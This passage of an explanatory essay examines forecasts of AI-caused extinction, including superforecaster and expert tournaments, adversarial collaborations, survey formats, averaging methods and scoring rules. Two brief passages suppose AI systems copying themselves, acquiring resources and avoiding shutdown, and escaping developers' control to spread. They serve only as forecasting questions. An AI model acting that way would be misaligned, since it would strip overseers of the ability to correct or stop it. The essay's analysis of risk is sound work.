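The superforecasters' median for extinction was well below 1%, yet they gave AI the largest share when FRI asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, and again when it asked them to divide the time of 100 new researchers. The experts did the same. When asked in the survey after the tournament to divide an imaginary $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on such risks, the superforecasters put AI second to nuclear weapons. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the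 margin. They were choosing only among catastrophic risks, so their answers don't show whether they would take money from hospitals to pay for AI safety.

Part of the superforecasters' low figure comes from doubt about when the technology will arrive. In the same later survey, FRI asked respondents to assume artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as deeply. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median for 2200 was 3%. Among the experts who answered, the median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and the median for 2200 was 7%. A superforecaster who becomes convinced that AGI will arrive by 2070 should therefore be near 1% for 2100, going by her own group's median. That is still well below the experts' 6%, so agreeing on the date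 wouldn't remove most of the gap.

Individual answers varied far more than the two medians suggest. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers on AI extinction by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%. The five AI experts who were best at predicting other people's answers had a median of 0.24%, so at least three of the 29 AI experts were below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

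### Why four months of argument changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that most of his dozen teammates had anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted calls.

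Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worries about AI, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. In an account that Scott Alexander quotes in a review on Astral Codex Ten, McCluskey says he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The tournament ended shortly before ChatGPT was released, so he had less to show them than he would have had a year later.

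The experts' 3% also partly reflects who signed up and who stayed, so it is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters), and one commenter suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

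Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed version of the results. If both sides had been weighing the evidence impartially, each should have changed its forecasts after learning that well-informed people disagreed. They may instead have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, which carries less risk of embarrassment when the outcome won't be known for decades. As support, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The difference between their short-run and long-run forecasts is weak evidence, because anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable would also forecast this way. Their misjudgement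 of other people's views is stronger evidence because it is harder to explain in another way.

FRI also found that people with high estimates for AI risk tended to have high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This would be expected if they and others disagreed partly about how fragile the world is in general, a question that arguments about AI are unlikely to settle.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

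Alexander also suspected that many tournament participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction and didn't have time to absorb them. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the collaboration.

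FRI chose 22 people because their views on AI risk were far apart. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. FRI expected the other eleven, the "concerned" group, to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It found them partly through the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Because of this selection, each group's median describes the views of one camp rather than those of a profession.

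The collaboration defined "existential catastrophe" narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI rules over a few million people and a thriving economy would not count.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics read essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp, and each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said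 this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The final answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned, so the two ranges did not overlap. The median probability that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned, so the disagreement was not mainly about whether a few people would survive.

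By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, says in an interview that he has no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement when 50 to 100 hours did not (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). That considerably weakens Alexander's suspicion, at least for people this engaged.

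### What the best test questions would settle

A more hopeful theory was that the two camps expected different things in the next few years. If so, the answer to a question that closes by 2030 could show which camp was right. Participants and staff suggested about 250 such questions. FRI chose the best ones and asked each person how likely a "yes" was, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe by 2100 if the answer were yes.

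These answers measure how informative a question is to someone. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 25%, because nobody can expect in advance to become more or less worried. The question's value depends on how far she moves on average, in either direction. According to the report, a question like this one is only 5–10% as informative as an oracle who reveals whether AI causes the catastrophe. For at least half of the participants in each camp, the search produced a question at least that informative.

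One of the best questions for bringing the camps closer together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find before 2030 that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap on average from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

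Karger explains that the effect is so small because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. A positive finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%, still far below the concerned group's. Without one, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%. Nearly all the narrowing would therefore have to come from the concerned group, whose estimate would fall somewhat if years passed without a model showing these abilities. But a positive finding would matter a good deal for the below-1% argument, because it would raise the typical sceptic's estimate to about 1%.

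The two groups also differed in what evidence would change their minds. The most informative questions for the sceptics concerned lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI do what people intend. Many widely reported measures, such as AI's near-term effects on the economy, would change neither group's views much.

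### Closer over a thousand years

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

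The two groups reached those dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

The two groups' estimates are close for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this agreement to both the longer period and the wider list of bad outcomes. Nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, so the 30% deserves little trust as a prediction, but it does show that the sceptics' 0.12% estimate did not come from a belief that AI is safe. They mostly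 expect the trouble later, which is a reason for less urgency, though people who expect a distant danger may still want to start work on it early.

Several sceptics said their own low estimates worried them. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another held that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Remarks from a few participants can't represent the views of all superforecasters, but they show that people can put the risk of existential catastrophe below 1% and still reject the rule that small chances deserve little attention.

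### The LEAP panel's figures for 2026

FRI now runs a survey called LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In it, 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make new forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. Arvind Narayanan, who distrusts probabilities of AI extinction, co-authored the paper.

In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe, defined as in the XPT. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians.

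| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Only one of these six numbers is below 1%. An expert who expects slow progress can say that a catastrophe this decade is very unlikely, but even she puts the chance at 1% by mid-century. Most people would give both scenarios some chance, and progress could also fall between them, so the typical expert's overall figure for 2100 is presumably between 2% and 10%.

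These experts are less worried than those in the XPT. Their 10% for 2100 assumes very fast progress, yet it is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption. Their 2% for the slow scenario is very close to the superforecasters' 2022 figure. These lower forecasts suggest that the gap between experts and superforecasters in the tournament depended partly on which experts took part. They don't show that anyone became less worried, because FRI recruited different people for the panel.

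The written reasons help explain the lower forecasts. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to strict protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity, so their forecasts already depend on governments acting.

The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, their median estimate for 2100 is 15%, and the typical expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is roughly 30%. How AI ranks against pandemics and nuclear war therefore depends heavily on how fast AI progresses over the next few years.

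FRI's summary of the wave doesn't give superforecasters' estimates for an AI catastrophe, but it does give their estimate for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Their median was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters are evidently willing to give high probabilities for harm from AI. Their doubts in 2022 were about harm on the scale of a tenth of humanity or more, and the summary doesn't show whether their views on that have changed.

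The tenth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits such as longer lives and fewer deaths from disease. The panel's latest figures on catastrophe are therefore still those from May and June.

### Whether a good short-range record should count

The case for deferring to superforecasters on AI is that they have beaten other forecasters on questions about politics and economics, spend a long time on each answer, and may be less prone to groupthink than specialists who have built careers around a danger. In the XPT, the people who were best at predicting others' answers also gave lower risks. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on that measure, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters.

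Hadshar warns against giving that last point too much weight. Superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Members of a small community who have argued with each other for years would predict each other's forecasts well even without special insight into AI.

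Superforecasters' record also covers short periods. In the forecasting project where they established it, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite work by Tetlock in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead still beat simple historical averages on some types of question, though they were much less accurate than over two years. Nobody has tested forecasters on 78-year forecasts of an unprecedented event.

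By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, so the Forecasting Research Institute could at least check whether people who did well on short-range questions tended to hold particular views about the long run. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

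Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. FRI checked how much probability each group had given to the actual results on four tests of AI ability. Three were benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
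|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2022 the superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030. All four results reflect the same surge in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than four separate ones. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on carbon capture. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

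The superforecasters misjudged the speed of AI, which weakens any part of their estimate of its danger that depended on AGI coming late. Their own answers about AGI by 2070 suggest that this part was substantial. But the error doesn't show that they misjudged the danger, because those in the sceptics' camp already expected powerful AI by 2100 and still thought extinction very unlikely.

More recent forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. This suggests that good forecasters can predict AI progress over a year, at least on benchmarks.

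In its 2025 check, FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views of long-run risks. So, at least on what the tournament has measured so far, sceptics can't cite the superforecasters' skill as evidence that 0.38% is nearer the truth than 3%, and worried experts can't cite the AI benchmarks as evidence for the reverse. More questions close in 2030, including whether AGI will exist by then, which superforecasters put at 1% and experts at 9%.

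Some groups with good records also give higher estimates. A commenter on FRI's announcement pointed out that Alexander's review of his own forecasting contest had singled out Samotsvety, a small forecasting team, and Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for unusually strong results. The commenter added that forecasters at both were more worried about AI than the average superforecaster, but conceded that so few cases prove little and that people in these communities influence each other. When Hadshar compared estimates of the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the Metaculus figure was 3.99% and the XPT superforecasters' was 2.13%. Alexander had cited a Metaculus figure of 15% for AI catastrophe in mid-2023, so the site's estimates can change a lot.

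Samotsvety (2024) put the chance that AI causes more than a million deaths in a single year within the next decade at about 10%. The six individual answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and one forecaster said their estimate varied between 0.2% and 20%. These figures do not necessarily contradict the superforecasters' lower ones, because the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe was more than 800 times as many deaths, and at least one Samotsvety forecaster included wars fought with AI. The team rated war (23%) and natural pandemics (22%) as more likely than AI to kill a million people in a year.

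## How small probabilities are asked for, combined and scored

The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI researchers' 5% both summarize answers that individuals typed into a form. The researchers running the studies chose the wording and units, combined dozens or thousands of answers into one number, and could score that number only on the few questions that have closed. These choices seldom make much difference to a probability around 40%, but near 1% they can change the published figure by a factor of ten or more, which is about the size of the gap between 0.38% and 5%.

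### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

Respondents tend to give round numbers. Rounding 32% to 30% does little harm, but rounding 1 in 5,000 up to 1% multiplies it by fifty. On at least some subjects, finer answers carry information. A post by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which tries to forecast mass killings, describes work by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her co-authors on geopolitical forecasts. When they grouped the forecasts into broader bins, accuracy fell at every skill level, and it fell most for the best forecasters. Few geopolitical questions involve tiny probabilities, so this doesn't prove that anyone can tell 0.1% from 0.3%, but it is a good reason to let respondents give answers that precise.

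An answer of 50% is ambiguous in a different way. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that people who have no idea often answer 50%, as in "fifty-fifty", without meaning that the event is as likely as not. A few such answers can distort an average. If 95 people answer 1% and five answer 50% because they don't know, the mean is about 3.5%, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone which answers meant "I don't know".

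People also tend to overestimate rare dangers. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues asked Americans to estimate the yearly deaths from each of 41 causes. Participants guessed too high for rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes, and too low for common ones such as strokes and diabetes. They also gave higher estimates for the other causes if they were first told how many people die in car accidents than if they were first told the smaller number who die by electrocution.

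A sceptic might conclude that the experts' figures for AI extinction are too high for the same reason. That is possible, but Lichtenstein could check her participants' estimates against death records, and no such records exist for AI. To show that experts overestimate a rare danger, the sceptic would first have to show that it is rare. People can also underestimate small probabilities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that people give too much weight to a near-zero probability when a question draws their attention to it, and too little, or none, when nothing does. A survey about extinction draws attention to the risk, while a government setting its annual budget may never consider it.

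Splitting an outcome into parts usually raises its judged probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that students put the chance that a random death has a natural cause at 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their answers added up to 73%. The same effect may explain why the median ESPAI estimate was higher for loss of control than for all routes to catastrophe together.

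A different kind of splitting, into steps that must all happen, lowers the estimate. If a forecaster gives each of seven such steps a 50% chance, multiplying them gives a 0.8% chance of catastrophe. At 60% each, the result is 2.8%. An error of ten percentage points on each step, which few people would notice making, is enough to move the estimate across 1%.

### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute tested two answer formats on 912 college graduates from the general public, whom it surveyed alongside the XPT. They first answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the institute showed the same group ten reference odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

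| Outcome by 2100 (public medians) | In percentages | As "1 in X" | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Neither set of answers seems to reflect a settled belief. Taken literally, the "1 in X" medians mean that extinction from any cause this century is less likely than a random newborn becoming president. But people whose typical answer can shrink 750,000-fold when the answer format changes didn't have a firm 5% in mind either. A sceptic can fairly use this experiment to discount the public's 2% for AI, but not to replace it with 1 in 30 million.

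The institute changed both the units and the examples, so the experiment can't show which mattered. One commenter blamed the examples, since most people who have just read about lightning and presidents will be thinking in very long odds. Another thought the units were enough to explain the results, because people see odds mostly in lotteries and percentages mostly in elections. A cleaner experiment would show some people percentages beside very unlikely events, and others "1 in X" beside everyday ones, such as a die landing on five. Lichtenstein's result with the starting figures favours the examples as the explanation, though the effect she found was far smaller.

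*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing risks in the "1 in X" format, such as 1 in 500 and 1 in 700, may take the bigger number for the bigger risk. It suggests that giving the same figure in more than one format helps, and that for chances below 1%, counts of people out of a fixed total may work better than percentages with decimals. Five in 1,000 is easy to compare with one in 1,000, but a fixed total doesn't help people who can't picture the group. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes questioning medical specialists about cancer of the oesophagus, which is uncommon in the Netherlands. The specialists found it hard or impossible to visualise a hundred patients with the particular features in question. They were also uncomfortable with a plain line from 0 to 1 because it gave them so little to go by, and when they marked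 several answers on one line, they seemed to space the marks to look neat.

For the below-1% argument, it matters more whether the XPT's superforecasters and experts would have shifted their estimates as the public did. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If new units and examples lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% a thousandfold and the experts' 3% ten-thousandfold, both estimates would be around 1 in 300,000, the same as the lifetime odds of being killed by lightning.

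There is some evidence against a shift that large, at least among superforecasters. Answering in percentages, they gave AI extinction by 2030 a median probability of 0.0001%, so the format didn't stop them from using tiny numbers when they thought those were right. ESPAI respondents, who spent minutes on a whole survey, had less protection against such a shift. Ezra Karger, who ran the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's numbers may be too high or too low.

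Karger and colleagues propose that researchers fix the probability and let the forecaster choose the outcome, so that she never has to come up with a tiny percentage. For example, a researcher could ask how high the death toll from AI would have to be for her to put the chance of that many deaths below 1%, or below 0.1%. They also propose giving forecasters practice in simulated worlds where events with chances below 1% come up often enough to learn from. Both ideas seem sensible, but practice in a simulation helps only if the skill carries over to the real world, and Karger and colleagues concede that training seldom transfers easily between subjects.

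### A percentage that wasn't a probability

Sometimes a published report misdescribes respondents' sound answers. In an early round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and then reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) showed that the form had instead asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

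A predicted share of votes is different from a probability, just as a party that expects 55% of the vote may be 95% sure of winning. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her average expectation for the share is 0.2 × 90% plus 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. The share she thinks most likely is 10%. Neither number is her 20%, and which of them she should enter depends on how the institute grades the answers. (It uses squared errors, so the better answer is 26%.)

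The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a panel vote at least produces a result to grade the forecasts against. That is a real advantage, but the new wording can't show what respondents meant. The question was more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it.

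The critic also complained that even the slow scenario assumes very capable AI, so a respondent who expects less capable AI has to treat "slow" as the nearest match.

None of this affects the panel's 2026 figures for catastrophe, which came from separate questions. But weighting the experts' estimate under rapid progress by 23% to get one overall figure for 2100 would mistake a share of votes for the probability of that scenario.

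### Five answers, four averages

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The answers in the XPT were spread more widely than this. The median is 1%. The arithmetic mean, which is the sum divided by five, is about 12.2%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five answers, is about 0.9%. A fourth method takes the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and converts the result back into a probability. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* applies all four methods to the XPT's answers.

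So the same opinions support "below 1%", "exactly 1%" and "about 12%". The table also shows what happens when only the most worried or only the least worried forecaster changes her answer.

| Method | The five answers | If 50% becomes 99% | If 0.01% becomes one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2% | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| Geometric mean | 0.87% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
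| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.10% |

The median is the right choice for describing what a typical respondent thinks. Careless answers and answers of 50% that mean "no idea" hardly affect it, so it suits a large survey of hurried people. But it ignores how far the other answers are from it. Even if the two most worried forecasters in the example had proof that they were right, the median would stay at 1% until one of the others changed her mind.

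The arithmetic mean suits a decision-maker who thinks one of the five forecasters is right but can't tell which. If she gives each a one-in-five chance of being right, her own probability must be 12.2%. The 50% answer alone contributes 10 of those 12.2 percentage points, so she needs some confidence that the person who gave it meant it. The lowest forecasts have almost no influence: the mean is the same to one decimal place whether the most sceptical forecaster says 1 in 10,000 or one in a billion.

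A geometric mean makes sense if all five are estimating the same quantity from similar evidence, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Errors in small probabilities may well follow that pattern. But one extreme sceptic can greatly lower the result, as the last column shows, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. The analysis of dispersion leaves out the XPT participants who answered zero, which makes the calculation possible but excludes the most sceptical people. Replacing each zero with a tiny number is no better, because the result then depends on which number the analyst chooses.

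Another fault of the plain geometric mean is that its probabilities for a catastrophe and for no catastrophe don't add up to 100%. For the five forecasters, it gives 0.87% for a catastrophe and 85% for no catastrophe, a total of about 86%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead fixes this.

ESPAI's mean on the general extinction question was more than three times its median. In the XPT, about one in twenty of the participants who didn't answer zero put AI extinction by 2100 at 37% or more. Those answers would lift the arithmetic mean above 1.5% even if everyone else had answered zero. Anyone who quotes either a median or a mean needs a reason for the choice, because the median sets aside the worried minority and the mean gives them most of the weight.

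Published margins of error are easy to misread. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found the interval around the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes surprisingly narrow, since its upper end was only about twice its lower end. Others explained that such an interval measures how precisely the survey estimated the median forecast and leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. The interval also narrows when answers cluster on round numbers.

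No method of averaging can remove an error that everyone shares. Pooling works when errors are independent, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. If asking for percentages pushes everyone's estimates up, or if everyone underestimates how fast AI will improve, the median and both kinds of mean will be wrong in the same direction.

### How little a quiet record proves

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule can be used to grade a forecast. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Some researchers, including Karger, use a version twice as large. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the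 forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and worse forecasts score further below zero.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.6 |

When an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance beats one who gave it 1% by about 0.0001 on the Brier score. On an ordinary question, a forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens beats one who gives it 60% by 0.07, or 700 times as much. A forecaster trying to raise their Brier ranking therefore has almost no reason to spend time deciding between 0.1% and 1%.

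Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for dangers like these because it separates small probabilities more sharply. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% scores 2.3 points lower than one who said 1%, and would need about 254 questions where the event doesn't happen to make up the loss. A forecaster who said zero scores minus infinity and can never recover, whereas under the Brier score she would take the maximum penalty on that question and could still recover. But no such catastrophe has happened so far, and when the event doesn't happen, even the logarithmic score separates 0.1% from 1% by only 0.009 points.

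Extinction forecasts are even harder to score because only survivors can grade them. Every graded forecast will therefore fall in the "no event" columns, where the lower probability always scores better. A forecaster who cares only about her score should answer zero whatever she believes, so in practice even a proper scoring rule fails to reward her for reporting her true belief.

For dangers that leave survivors, a long enough record could in principle show whether a forecaster's "1%" is right. Suppose the forecaster gives 1% to each of many unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% is the true rate, the chance of that result over 100 questions is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so it proves little. A true rate of 1% starts to look unlikely only after about 300 questions, when the chance has fallen to about 5%. Testing a claim of 0.1% the same way takes about 3,000 questions,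 and testing the superforecasters' 0.38% takes nearly 800.

Those questions have to be independent, which rules out asking 300 questions about AI catastrophe. All 300 would concern one technology, so a single surprise could change most of the answers together. Researchers could instead test forecasters on hundreds of unrelated rare events, such as eruptions of particular volcanoes or sudden resignations. This would show whether the forecasters can handle small probabilities, but not whether they understand AI.

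The people who developed superforecasting have been fairly frank about this limit. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, and several co-authors criticised the programme for presenting contest-style forecasting as a way to assess such events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts make better judgements, which required questions that resolve quickly, and that assessing rare and extreme events was never the goal. They add that they aim to catch real dangers with few false alarms, while Taleb wants warnings of dangers to the whole system even if many turn out false. The reply is fair, but it also limits what anyone can claim for the 0.38% estimate.

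Forecasts of AI progress face a milder version of the problem. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Language models drafted most of the report's text under human direction.

Some scholars argue that forecasters should lose more points for underestimating a risk of extinction than for overestimating it, because underestimating it is a far worse mistake. Karger and colleagues think this would confuse forecasters and damage the credibility of their numbers. They would keep the forecast neutral and let policy-makers weigh the two kinds of mistake afterwards. Even if officials ignored any risk below a "noticeability threshold" of, say, 1%, Karger and colleagues would educate the officials rather than change the forecast.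 That seems right. If forecasters believed that officials ignored a risk of 0.9% but not one of 1.1%, some would start writing 1.1%, and then nobody could learn anything from whether a forecast was above or below the threshold.

### Grading forecasts without waiting

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-range questions, is one way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In the design that Karger and colleagues describe, organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into teams that can't consult each other, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The forecasts can be scored within days, even for a question about 2100.

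The method goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to readers in a newspaper contest who win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. The danger is that everyone learns to predict popular opinion instead of the truth. The designers argue that if the other team consists of careful people trying to find the truth, and nobody can collude, forecasters can best predict that team's answer by giving their own best guess at the truth.

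This method works much less well for a forecaster who knows something the others don't. If she has a good private reason to believe the risk is 20% but expects the other team to say 0.4%, she earns more by saying 0.4%. Payments meant to draw out honest estimates then reward her for hiding hers. Two teams will also score very well if they both settle lazily on 1% or share a misconception. The designers admit that agreement between teams does not guarantee truth. They would trust the method only where it has been shown to work, for example by predicting results that researchers can check. They report that on short-range questions, scores for matching the other team correlate closely with scores for accuracy. Nobody yet knows whether this holds for questions about 2100.

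Another substitute is to grade forecasters on early signs. Karger and colleagues suggest building clusters of short-range questions, each strongly connected with the distant outcome but only weakly with the others, so that every answer adds something new. Researchers can grade the short-range answers in the ordinary way, but the claim that some event in 2028 makes a catastrophe in 2080 more likely is one more opinion that nobody can check in time. In the adversarial collaboration, even the best questions of this kind seemed unlikely to bring the two camps much closer together.

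Conditional questions, which the same project used, make the connection explicit by asking how likely a catastrophe is with and without some earlier event. One advantage is that forecasters can check their answers for consistency immediately, without waiting to see what happens. Suppose a sceptic puts the overall risk at 0.5%. She also gives a 10% chance that an AI system will escape its developers' control and spread itself by 2030, and an 8% chance of catastrophe if it does. That path alone contributes 0.1 × 8%, or 0.8%, which is more than her total, so at least one of her three numbers has to change.

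Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that chance. Asking how the forecast would differ under different policies comes closer to what she needs.

A conditional forecast can be misleading about cause and effect. Governments are more likely to pass a strict AI law if AI has already proved dangerous. A forecaster could therefore give a higher risk of catastrophe "if the law passes" than "if it doesn't", while believing that the law itself reduces the risk. To avoid this, Karger and colleagues have forecasters imagine that a policy takes effect immediately, whatever the state of the world. That removes the misleading signal, but it also makes the question hypothetical, so the forecasts can't be checked against later events. Even with an ordinary conditional question,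 only one of the two branches happens, so the forecast for the other can never be scored.

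## How far an estimate below 1% can be trusted

Nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe in time to learn from the result, so judging an estimate means examining the reasoning behind it. People who put the chance far below 1% often start with history.

### The record of doom predictions

After Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, The New York Times compared fear of AI with earlier alarm over climate change and Covid. According to Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, which relays the article in Romanian, the article complains that prophets of doom extrapolate a rising trend to a possible fate for humanity and leave out a lot of complicated human behaviour. It accepts that some of these panics will prove better founded than others. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that any estimate should start from zero because human extinction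 has never happened, which makes its base rate zero.

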